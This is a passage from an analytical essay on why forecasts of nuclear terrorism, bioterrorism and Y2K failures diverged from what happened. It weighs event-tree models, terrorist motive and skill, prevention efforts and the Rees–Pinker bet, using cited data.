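The 2018 forecast is harder to excuse. It took into account everything governments had done up to the end of 2017, and he concluded that although the world was running faster it was "falling further behind". With three years of the decade already gone, a 51% chance by the end of 2024 meant nearly 10% a year, compared with 6.9% in his first forecast. Governments then did little of what he recommended. He wanted the United States to keep the limits on Iran's nuclear programme and revive nuclear security cooperation with Russia, but it left the Iran agreement in 2018 and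 the cooperation did not resume. Prevention after the forecast therefore does little to explain why no attack happened in the second decade.

### Bunn's model and Mueller's hurdles

Bunn and Mueller both treated a nuclear attack as a chain of steps, but their answers differ enormously. The method, called event tree analysis, comes from engineering, where analysts use it to estimate the chance of reactor accidents. The tree begins with a triggering event, such as a group's decision to seek a bomb, and branches at each later step. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence.

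*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) describes two inputs to Bunn's model. Bunn put the chance that a group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market at about 30% a year, and the chance that such an attempt would succeed at 20%. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance a year that a group gets material this way. Other routes to the material raise the total, and the remaining steps, such as building and delivering the bomb, lower it. The model's final figure of 29% a decade is equivalent to 3.4% a year.

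Mueller's chain of required steps is much longer. He argues that no state would give a bomb to terrorists it could not control, because investigators could trace the weapon to its source. Stolen weapons would have locks and need expert maintenance. A group would therefore have to steal or buy the nuclear material and make the bomb itself, relying on many paid accomplices, any of whom might betray it or sell it something useless. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, reports that Mueller counted 20 steps in the most likely scenario and put the chance of success at "worse than one in a million".

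If a plot must succeed at twenty steps and has an even chance at each, its overall chance of success is one in 1.05 million. If the chance at each step is one in three, the overall chance is one in 3.5 billion, close to the one in three billion that Downes and Hobbs quote from Mueller. Nobody could tell from the evidence whether the chance at each step is a half or a third, but using a third makes the overall chance more than 3,000 times smaller.

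Allison objected that Mueller had misunderstood the method. A group would have completed some of the steps before it tried to get material, so the probability of those steps at that point is 100%. Other steps, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country, are unnecessary. Mueller also assumed that owners would notice a theft, but according to Allison, nobody had reported the material missing in any of 18 documented cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

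Long chains also tend to understate the risk because the steps are not independent. A group that has completed ten difficult steps is probably unusually capable, so it has a better chance at the eleventh. Suppose that one group in 100 has a 90% chance at each of 20 steps, and the other 99 have a 40% chance. The average chance at each step is 40.5%, and raising that average to the 20th power gives about one in 70 million. But the capable group succeeds 12% of the time, so the true chance for a group picked at random is about one in 820. An analyst who gives every step an even chance can also lower the estimate just by dividing the same task into more steps.

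A short chain can make an attack look too likely, because the analyst may have left out things that could go wrong for the attackers. If Bunn's model overlooked two steps, each with an even chance of stopping the attack, its 29% estimate should be about 8%. Treating repeated attempts as independent can also inflate the result. A group with a 30% chance each year of trying to buy material would try about three times in a decade. If each attempt has a separate 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 49%. But if the 20% is the chance that any genuine seller exists, the attempts succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 20%.

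The inputs rest on little evidence. Bunn based his black-market figures on al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which obtained the material. By the exact binomial method, two failures in two attempts are compatible with any success rate up to 78%. Bunn acknowledged this limitation and invited readers who disagreed with his numbers to substitute their own.

### What such models can do

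Scouras writes in *Framing the Questions* that estimates of this danger "differ widely". Downes and Hobbs describe a spread of up to nine orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a billion. Part of that spread arises because they mix units, treating Allison's chance per decade as a chance per year and comparing it with a figure from Mueller that seems to be a chance per attempt. Correcting this closes only a small part of the gap.

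Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is what the risk scholar John Adams calls a "virtual risk", one for which no analyst has enough relevant data to give a meaningful probability. They add that event trees suit machines better than people, because terrorists adapt to countermeasures. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to taking hostages and attempting assassinations. Event trees also require analysts to enter the probability that a group will choose a particular course, which is one of the things the model should help them find out.

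They would instead use the models to make people state their assumptions, and compare versions to find exactly where people disagree and what to investigate. For example, Allison and Mueller dispute whether owners notice thefts, and researchers can study that question without agreeing on a final number.

The National Academies reached a less sweeping conclusion in 2023. Most of their earlier reports had found it infeasible to model an adversary's intentions with these methods, but a 2016 report allowed that risk assessments could include intentions. The methods have improved only slowly since 2010, and countries have not agreed on how to assess the threat.

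Sceptics have also misjudged terrorists' motives. A US intelligence estimate of 1986 concluded that a few terrorist groups could make a nuclear bomb but were unlikely to do so because of their political interests. That view, based on past behaviour and analysts' assumptions about terrorists' incentives, lasted for most of the next 15 years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then showed that some groups wanted to kill as many people as possible.

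There is some evidence for estimating the risk of nuclear terrorism, so Downes and Hobbs go too far when they compare the problem to estimating the chance of an alien invasion. People have tried to get nuclear weapons, thieves have stolen nuclear material, and the years without an attack make some estimates implausible. If Garwin's estimate of 20% a year had been right for every year since his testimony, the probability of 19 years without an attack would have been 1.4%.

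Allison thinks the exact probability matters little. He wrote in 2009 that the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance was "relatively insignificant" for policy, and in 2018 that it was not important whether the odds were 51% or 15%, because the consequences would be devastating and the precautions are cheap. This is a good argument for locking up uranium but a poor one for more expensive or harmful measures, which are Mueller's main complaint. He describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as essentially a war to prevent proliferation, and more than 100,000 people died in it. Whether such a policy is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the risk is 20% or one in a million.

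### Loose material and few buyers

Experience in the 1990s suggests that guards and locks are not the main thing keeping terrorists from a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and US intelligence concluded that nuclear facilities in the former Soviet states were poorly protected. The National Academies report several well-documented thefts of kilogram quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials that a bomb requires. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, call obtaining such material the main barrier for a technically sophisticated group, yet no terrorists built a bomb in the years when that barrier was unusually low.

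Data on trafficking, though patchy, suggest the same thing. According to Allison, the International Atomic Energy Agency's illicit trafficking database had listed 1,266 incidents by 2009, reported by 99 countries over 12 years. Eighteen of them involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mueller counted ten known thefts of highly enriched uranium over a decade, totalling less than 16 pounds, far too little for a bomb.

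These totals are minimums. Countries report to the database voluntarily, as Downes and Hobbs point out, and it can include only what somebody noticed. If owners rarely notice thefts, the known ones may be a small share of the total. In 2006 police in Georgia arrested a Russian man who had 100 grams of highly enriched uranium and claimed to have many kilograms more for sale. He was looking for a buyer, as one would expect if material was easier to find than serious customers.

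Very few terrorist groups seem to have made serious efforts to get nuclear weapons. Bunn and colleagues name only al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, along with suggestive evidence of interest among Chechen groups. The National Academies explain that most terrorists prefer familiar weapons because they could be caught at any time and want a high chance of success. A nuclear bomb project takes years and may produce nothing. It also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions, and a terrorist group is unlikely to include anyone who has built a nuclear weapon.

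The small number of attempts explains why no terrorist set off a nuclear bomb in the 1990s better than prevention does, because much of the prevention came later. With so few attempts, the record is also weak evidence that a determined group would fail.

### What prevention changed

The argument that prevention worked starts with the Soviet arsenal. In 1991, 14 of the 15 newly independent states had a total of 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for battlefields. That December, US defence secretary Dick Cheney said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, as many as 250 could go astray. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar won funding for a US programme to help the former Soviet states secure or destroy their weapons. By Lugar's count, the two sides had destroyed 6,624 warheads by 2005, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all of theirs.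 Allison writes that 25 years after Cheney's warning, nobody had found a loose weapon.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the programme. Mueller argues that Russia already had strong reasons to guard its weapons, since Chechen militants might have used a stolen one on Russian soil. But Russia was short of money, guards were badly paid, and other countries held part of the Soviet arsenal, so American help probably made some difference.

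Removing weapons-usable material has a clearer effect, because it leaves nothing to steal. Allison reports that 52 states had such material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 by 2016. His best example is Ukraine, which in 2010 still held enough for 15 bombs at sites that included Sevastopol, in Crimea. Ukraine announced in 2012 that all of it was gone. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine. The removal eliminated a real opportunity for theft, though there is no evidence that any of those groups would have tried to steal the material.

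The campaign against al-Qaeda is the only case in which prevention demonstrably interrupted a serious attempt. Bunn and colleagues describe a nuclear programme whose head reported to Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command. Shortly before the attacks of September 2001, Zawahiri and Osama bin Laden discussed nuclear weapons at length with two Pakistani nuclear scientists. The United States and its allies then invaded Afghanistan, which deprived the group of its sanctuary, and killed or captured most of its leaders.

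Even so, there is no public evidence that al-Qaeda ever solved its main problem, which was obtaining nuclear material. US intelligence judged after the attacks that the group could make a crude bomb if it had the material. In 2002 and 2003, after losing its bases, al-Qaeda tried to buy three objects that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons. The campaign probably ended the most dangerous programme of its kind, but nobody knows how likely that programme was to succeed.

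Cooperation between the United States and Russia on nuclear security almost entirely ended after 2014, and no terrorist set off a nuclear bomb in the following decade. This weakens any claim that only constant joint effort kept terrorists from doing so. It is weaker evidence about the value of the earlier work, because ending cooperation did not bring back the warheads already destroyed or the uranium already removed.

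The number of groups willing and able to try is less stable. The Islamic State acquired the necessary resources within months. The US intelligence community's 2014 assessment of threats to the country did not mention it, and by that June it had seized much of Iraq and Syria. At its height, according to Bunn and colleagues, it had more money, territory and people than al-Qaeda ever had, as well as experience of running large projects. In 2015 Belgian police found that some of its operatives had spent hours filming the home of a senior official at a nuclear research centre, and investigators could not establish why. But Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence of a focused nuclear programme, and as far as anyone knows the group used its resources for other purposes.

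## Why did the 2001 anthrax letters not begin a wave of bioterrorism?

Unlike nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism has already happened. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters carried phrases such as "Death to America", and to the Bush administration they seemed to show that terrorists had begun to use weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories, was solely responsible. No court tested that conclusion, and Righetti calls Ivins only the suspect.

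Imitators followed, but they posted harmless white powder. As far as anyone knows, nobody has repeated the attack.

### The commission's forecast

In December 2008 the WMD Commission, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, reported that a terrorist incident with such weapons was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013 unless countries acted quickly and decisively. It thought a biological incident more likely than a nuclear one. The forecast was conditional, like Allison's. In the first week of 2014, Mauroni wrote in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (2014) that the date had passed with no such incident anywhere in the world, only anthrax hoaxes and a few failed attempts to use ricin, a plant poison.

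Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, left out the FBI's much wider definition, which includes any amount of chemical, biological or radiological material. Under a broad enough definition, the commission was right. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, a summary of the University of Maryland's databases on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counts 12 attacks with such weapons in 2010 alone, nine of them in Afghanistan.

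If "more likely than not" means 51%, the forecast implies a risk of about 13% a year, nearly twice what Allison's first forecast implied. Even so, if the five years count as quiet, that outcome was only about twice as likely if the risk was near zero as if the forecast was right.

### The Rees–Pinker bet and the origin of COVID-19

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet on the website Long Bets that one instance of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning before 2021, would claim a million casualties in the space of six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist who had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, took the other side in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

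The two men gave their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees compared biotechnology to finance, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. Pinker argued that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". He added that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. He also thought social rewards distort such forecasts, because "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive".

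COVID-19 killed far more people than the bet required. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depends on where the virus came from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, so Pinker would have won. The two men agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that Covid more likely than not came from a laboratory leak. Pinker explained in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that the test came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A few weeks before the deadline none of the agencies had done so, and Ridley expected none to, so on those terms Pinker wins the bet.

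That outcome mostly reflects the agencies' silence, and Pinker wrote that winning would not resolve the scientific question. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 60%, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards one. Other assessments favour an animal origin. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the subject reported in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports one, as 23 of its 27 original members explain in *COVID's origins*, an article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's site. The question remains open. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* describes another wager, on whether two years of new evidence would shift polls of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) towards a leak. The forecasters still favour a natural origin about as strongly as before.

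A laboratory origin for the virus would support Rees's forecast much more strongly than an animal origin would count against it. For someone deciding whether the chance of a man-made event on that scale during the period of the bet was 50% or 2%, an animal origin would mean that no such event happened, which favours the 2% estimate by about 2 to 1. A laboratory leak would favour the 50% estimate by 25 to 1. Anyone who thinks a leak at all likely should therefore be slow to treat the bet as a win for optimism about biotechnology in general.

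The virus's origin matters much less for deliberate misuse, because neither of the two leading explanations, an animal source and a laboratory accident, involves anyone releasing it on purpose. Proof of a leak would show that research can start a pandemic, but not how many people would try to start one.

### What groups with money and scientists achieved

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs and tens of thousands of followers, is the best test of how much money helps a group build weapons of mass destruction. It recruited highly educated scientists and, by Righetti's figures, was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, of which it spent about $60 million on such weapons. Its attempts to make and spray a biological agent failed. Righetti, citing a 2012 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, considers the cult's production conditions a plausible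 cause. Its chemical work went further, and in March 1995 its members killed 13 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway.

Al-Qaeda had an income of about $30 million a year and spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September, adjusted for inflation. Its leaders wanted unconventional weapons, but they directed their scientists towards chemicals and anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. The group never carried out a biological attack.

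Islamic State had the most people. It had about 30,000 fighters, drew some 40,000 recruits from around the world, and could tax a population larger than New York City's. It used crude chlorine weapons dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it loaded weak mustard gas into bombs and rockets. Binder reports very little sign of significant biological work by any insurgent group, and those that took an interest only explored the idea.

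Governments have also struggled to build biological weapons. Righetti gives the cost of South Africa's programme as $30 million and Iraq's as $80 million, so Aum spent about as much as a small state. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Cross and Carus counted only about two dozen countries that had organised such programmes since 1900. Most of the programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The major exception was the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades.

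These failures show that money and educated recruits are not enough, at least for a small, secret programme. A skilled individual might still succeed. If the FBI is right, the 2001 anthrax attacker, who did kill people, was a specialist who already had a laboratory.

### Counting the cases

According to Binder, the Maryland database has recorded 593 events since 1990 in which a group or individual outside government, usually with an ideological motive, plotted, attempted or carried out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 77% involved chemicals and 22% a biological agent. Half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins cannot spread from person to person, so they cannot cause an epidemic.

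How many cases there have been depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | Period | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist events of every kind, in the Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | more than 200,000 |
| Events in that database that involved biological weapons | 1970–2019 | 38 |
| Plots and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in the Maryland database | 1990–2024 | 593 |
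| Those that involved a biological agent | 1990–2024 | about 132 |
| Biological attacks that someone carried out or attempted | 1990–2024 | 28 |
| Righetti's count of people pursuing biological agents, from the Maryland database | 1993–2024 | 13 |

Righetti's figure of 13 is much narrower than other counts from the same database, including the 130 biological cases he uses elsewhere in his study. He gives the 13 while asking which past attackers might have wanted an epidemic weapon if they could have had one, so he seems to have left out most cases involving toxins and petty poisonings. About half of the 13 had a degree in science or engineering. Another researcher's list, which he also uses, contains about two science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent.

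The conclusions we can draw from these failures depend on which attacks we count. None of these attacks killed thousands of people. The 284 attacks of all kinds in the Maryland database caused 546 known deaths in 35 years. If all 28 biological attacks count as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such an attack causes mass deaths is 10%. With 13 trials the limit is 21%, and with two it is 78%. The record provides considerable evidence about amateurs with toxins but hardly any about a competent attempt to start an epidemic.

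Ideologically motivated events increased quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000, so the anthrax letters came near the start of a decline. Binder finds three periods with many attacks, each the work of particular organisations in particular places: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an insurgency. These waves were mostly chemical attacks by organisations at war or in conflict with a state, and they ended when those organisations declined. The last attack or attempted attack with a biological agent other than a toxin was in 2011.

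All these counts come from public sources, and some cases never become public. Some specialists think, for example, that attempts to use ricin far outnumber the published cases.

### Skill and organisation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that tacit knowledge and poor organisation explain much of this failure. People usually learn the necessary judgement from someone who already has it, and a weapons project needs several kinds of expertise, so its members have to teach and correct each other. Secrecy makes this harder, because a terrorist cannot ask a stranger for help, advertise for staff or let colleagues see the whole plan.

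The 2001 letters fit this account well. The man the FBI identified as the sender had the training, materials and laboratory he needed. Imitators could copy the envelopes and threats, but they could not make the anthrax. Binder finds that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill or experience, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and done only by criminal insiders.

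The evidence on education is less clear. The Maryland researchers also keep a list of 541 individuals who used or pursued these weapons, including ordinary criminals. They know the education of only 148, of whom 105 had at least some university study. That share may overstate how educated the whole group is, because newspapers and courts are probably more likely to mention a suspect's degree than the lack of one. In any case, a degree in medicine or engineering doesn't supply the particular skills that Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind.

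Low skill has not stopped people from killing on a smaller scale. Twelve individuals on the list each carried out plots that killed five or more people, and together they killed 203. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and Binder's team knows of only one with advanced education. So lack of skill can explain why there has been no large biological attack, but not why ideological terrorists have carried out so few small poisonings.

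Righetti also reports a serious objection to the argument from tacit knowledge. Many of its case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and methods have since become simpler and training easier to find. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought that most novices could succeed using online resources and courses. Numerical estimates in an expert survey he used ranged over several orders of magnitude. His own central estimate is that one in five people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus in a working laboratory, compared with one in 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

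Rees wrote on Long Bets that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Righetti's estimate that 89,000 people could engineer a virus is in that range. If it is even roughly right, Rees was correct about how widely the ability would spread, and something other than a lack of skill has kept those people from using it.

### Willingness to kill indiscriminately

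An obvious possible explanation is that almost no terrorists want to carry out biological attacks. Most want attention, recruits or concessions, and spreading a contagious disease is a poor way to get any of these. It would also infect their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both steered their scientists towards weapons that are not contagious. Righetti adds that COVID-19, which showed how much damage a virus can do, does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in either group's thinking.

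Cross and Carus argue that countries have rarely used biological weapons, and that the weapons' low military value explains this better than technical difficulty or moral taboo does. Only Japan has used them on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. Cross and Carus treat the absence of any known use since the 2001 letters as further evidence that governments, and "arguably" others, have little interest in such weapons.

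Governments avoid weapons they cannot aim because they have territory, troops and populations to protect. Rees and Pinker both accept that governments and terrorist groups with specific aims will hold back for this reason. They fear a loner with expertise who doesn't care who dies. Such people are very rare, but groups with similar wishes have existed. In the 1970s a small group in Chicago called RISE sought biological weapons in order to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with people who shared its environmental beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo had an apocalyptic creed and ample funds.

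The letters are weak evidence that the sender wanted to kill many people. They seem to have been meant at least partly to spread fear, and mailing anthrax to individuals is a poor way to kill on a large scale. If Ivins sent the letters, the best-qualified attacker on record either did not want to cause a catastrophe or did not try to.

### Guns, bombs and vehicles

Even a terrorist who wants to kill many strangers has easier ways to do it than with a biological weapon. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead at a nightclub in Orlando, nearly ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. On New Year's Day 2025 a man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans. Al-Qaeda spent $900,000 on the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, or about $300 per death. Aum spent $60 million and killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway, at more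 than $4 million per death. Aum also made other attacks and could have reused some of its equipment, but accounting for this would not close a gap of more than ten thousand times.

The best direct evidence of this preference comes from abandoned plots. Binder's data include 32 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in at least 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2016 a couple in Britain who had planned to use ricin switched to a bomb. In 2017 a Sydney cell directed by an Islamic State controller in Syria dropped a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to chemicals when that failed, before the police intervened. Binder suspects that many successful bombers and gunmen first considered an unconventional weapon, but nobody has shown this.

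Most of these plots involved chemicals, so they are only an indirect guide to biological ones. Still, they count against the idea that terrorists have no interest in unconventional weapons. The plotters were interested, but they found the work too hard or too slow and chose something that worked. Binder mentions that this matters for policing, since a government might reasonably prefer not to push plotters away from an unconventional weapon if they are likely to fail with it but succeed with a bomb.

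Terrorists do not always choose the most reliable method. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for 11 September because of its scale and complexity, but then approved it.

### Police work and biodefence

In the Maryland database, 309 of the 593 events never became attacks. Some plotters gave up, and the authorities stopped others. Binder reports that the number of such plots rose steadily from 1990 to 2005, fell sharply, and then rose and fell again. These changes appear to match periods of stronger enforcement. That is reasonable evidence that the police catch plotters, but weaker evidence that they have prevented a catastrophe, because most of those plotters had little chance of causing one.

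It is unclear how likely the police would be to catch a capable loner. According to research that Righetti cites, an average of about 1,900 days passed between a lone terrorist's first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. But one study found that 76% of lone attackers leaked something about their plans. Chance also plays a part. A building violation led officials to an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, before they knew what it was.

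Mauroni doubted that successful policy explained why the WMD Commission's forecast had failed. The American campaign against al-Qaeda might have discouraged other groups from seeking such weapons, he wrote, or they might never have been "that interested or capable". He was harsher about biodefence. The United States had spent billions of dollars on medical countermeasures with slow results, and had handed much of the task to public health agencies, which understandably cared more about malaria and influenza than about anthrax. He thought this had left the country without a viable programme against bioterrorism.

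Vaccines, medicines and disease surveillance mainly reduce deaths after an attack. They could explain a lack of attempts only if they deterred would-be attackers, and there is little sign of that. No large attack has tested them, so the years without one provide almost no evidence about whether they would work.

Prevention explains why some programmes ended. The war in Afghanistan disrupted al-Qaeda's, and military defeat ended Islamic State's production of chemical weapons. But neither group had a working biological weapon when its enemies drove it out, and Aum had tried and failed to make one before its subway attack made it notorious.

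### Why it matters which barrier held

Different explanations fit different kinds of attack. Lack of motive seems to have been the first barrier to attacks with a contagious disease, since the two largest jihadist organisations didn't want such a weapon and very few others did. Al-Qaeda and Aum had the motive to use anthrax and similar agents, but lack of skill or poor organisation stopped them. People with little training have killed with toxins or chemicals in small attacks, and the main reason there have not been more of these is probably that attackers prefer guns and bombs. Police work has helped throughout but does not explain the pattern on its own.

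This division is open to doubt because two different worlds, described here with invented numbers, could have produced the same record. In one, about ten people or groups make a serious attempt at a biological catastrophe every 25 years, and each has a 1% chance of success because the work is so hard. In the other, hardly anyone tries, so the expected number of serious attempts in 25 years is only 0.2, but each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

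| | Skill is the barrier | Motive is the barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts expected in 25 years | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds now | 1% | 50% |
| Probability of 25 years without a catastrophe | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds if the skill becomes easy to get | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of a catastrophe in the next 25 years | 89% | 18% |

Twenty-five years without a catastrophe are 90% likely in both of these worlds, so we can't use that record to tell which one we live in. If new tools or better teaching remove much of the difficulty while motives stay the same, catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the world with many serious attempts and remains fairly unlikely in the world with few. It therefore matters a great deal whether the number of serious attempts is 28, 13 or two.

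However, motive may change as the work gets easier. Righetti points out that people are less likely to begin a project they expect to take a year with a 1% chance of success than one they expect to take three months with a 20% chance. Part of what looks like a lack of motive may therefore be a sensible response to difficulty. The behavior of the plotters who gave up on chemicals and turned to bombs fits this explanation. In Righetti's scenario in which AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning, the number of people able to make a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. He assumes that the rate of attempts stays the same among trained biologists and doubles among everyone else.

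Researchers can measure skill by giving novices a harmless laboratory task and counting how many complete it, but they have no comparable experiment for measuring the wish to start an epidemic. Righetti expects uncertainty about motive to be the hardest to reduce in his model, although governments with secret intelligence may be able to do better.

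## Was the year 2000 computer problem prevented or exaggerated?

The world's computers had almost no serious failures on 1 January 2000, and both sides of a long argument took this as proof that they had been right. Supporters of the repair work said that organisations' years of repairs had succeeded. Sceptics replied that little had gone wrong even in places that made few repairs.

### The fault and its repair

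In the 1960s businesses kept much of their data on punched cards that held 80 characters each, and computer storage was expensive. Programmers therefore commonly wrote dates as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, and did not expect their programs to last until 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) explains that two-digit years can cause errors when the earlier date is in the 1900s and the later one in the 2000s. Programs can then make mistakes in sorting dates, checking whether something has expired, or calculating an age or a period of interest. For example, a program calculating the age in 2000 of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60 instead of 40. Some faults appeared before 2000. In 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

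Programmers had two main ways to repair a program. They could expand every year to four digits, which was reliable but slow, because all the programs and files that exchanged dates had to change together. Or they could make the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper but only postponed the fault. Many organisations bought new systems instead.

From about 1997 people also worried about embedded systems, the chips and small controllers inside lifts, pumps and power stations. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's work on the problem, recalled in an interview for *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000) that the world had 30 to 50 billion such chips, and that nobody, including the manufacturers, knew how many depended on the date.

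### Forecasts and spending

The Gartner Group, a technology research firm, sorted countries into four tiers by how prepared they were. It forecast what share of companies and government agencies in each tier would have at least one "mission-critical" failure, meaning a failure in a system they could not run without. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, printed the forecast in February 1999.

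| Tier | Examples | Forecast share with a mission-critical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | United States, Britain, Australia | 15% |
| 2 | Italy, France, South Korea | 33% |
| 3 | Germany, Japan, Bulgaria | 50% |
| 4 | Russia, China, Indonesia | 66% |

Gartner expected most of the disruption to be minor, with only 10% of failures lasting more than three days.

In July 1998, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, told colleagues there was a 5% chance of serious disruption across Britain, a 15% chance of lesser but significant disruption, a 60% chance of indirect harm from business failures overseas, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. Koskinen thought the outcome would have been much worse without the repairs. He said that if everyone had stopped work on them two years before the date, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened and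 "the world as we knew it would end".

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives a US Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business. For worldwide costs, it cites $320 billion from a market research firm and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence is poor. Koskinen thought $200 billion was more realistic because he estimated that the United States accounted for about half the total. Organisations would have spent some of the money anyway, since many used the deadline to replace old systems a few years early.

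### What went wrong in January 2000

The Senate committee found reports of hundreds of computer problems, none of which caused serious disruption. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, and payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, arrived late. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, but Thomas attributes this to a faulty repair.

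The worst case on Thomas's list took longer to discover. A computer system serving nine British hospitals had worked well for a decade, but from January 2000 it miscalculated pregnant women's ages. As a result, more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Staff recognised the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with Down's syndrome.

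The reports probably understate the number of failures. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some. The timing helped limit disruption. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, passes on a report that electricity use on New Year's Eve was a third of its normal level because so much equipment was switched off. Some power equipment failed, but other plants easily covered the loss.

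### Quiggin's natural experiment

The Australian economist John Quiggin doubted the danger before 2000. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, treats the date change as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher determine who takes a measure and who doesn't. Italy was widely thought the least prepared of the rich countries. The body it created to deal with the problem did not meet until February 1999, and that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely, as did many small firms and schools. All of them had few or no failures.

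Quiggin also points out that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new dates months early, and no critical system failed. Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many afterwards. Quiggin therefore concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero.

That is slightly too strong. By the rule of three, a year with no critical failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three for that year, and so with an expected number of about six in the period that followed. Six failures worldwide would hardly be a catastrophe, so the argument still holds. It is weaker for embedded systems, because the new financial year tested accounting programs that look ahead but not clocks that would go wrong only at midnight on 31 December. Gartner expected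 failures in embedded systems to jump at that moment.

Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that "fix on failure" would have been enough for nearly everything. Under this policy, an organisation repairs in advance only the few systems that must never stop, and repairs the rest when they break.

Other evidence for this view predates the outcome. Three weeks before 1 January 2000, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reported on a survey of Anderson's university, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges ran everything from payrolls and kitchens to particle accelerators. Staff had found plenty of faulty equipment, including alarm systems and laboratory counters, but no fault that would have seriously harmed the university's work if ignored until January. Anderson had bought a country house with a well and a wood stove in 1996, partly for fear of the bug, but by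 December 1999 the well had broken and he was unsure whether he would bother to fix it.

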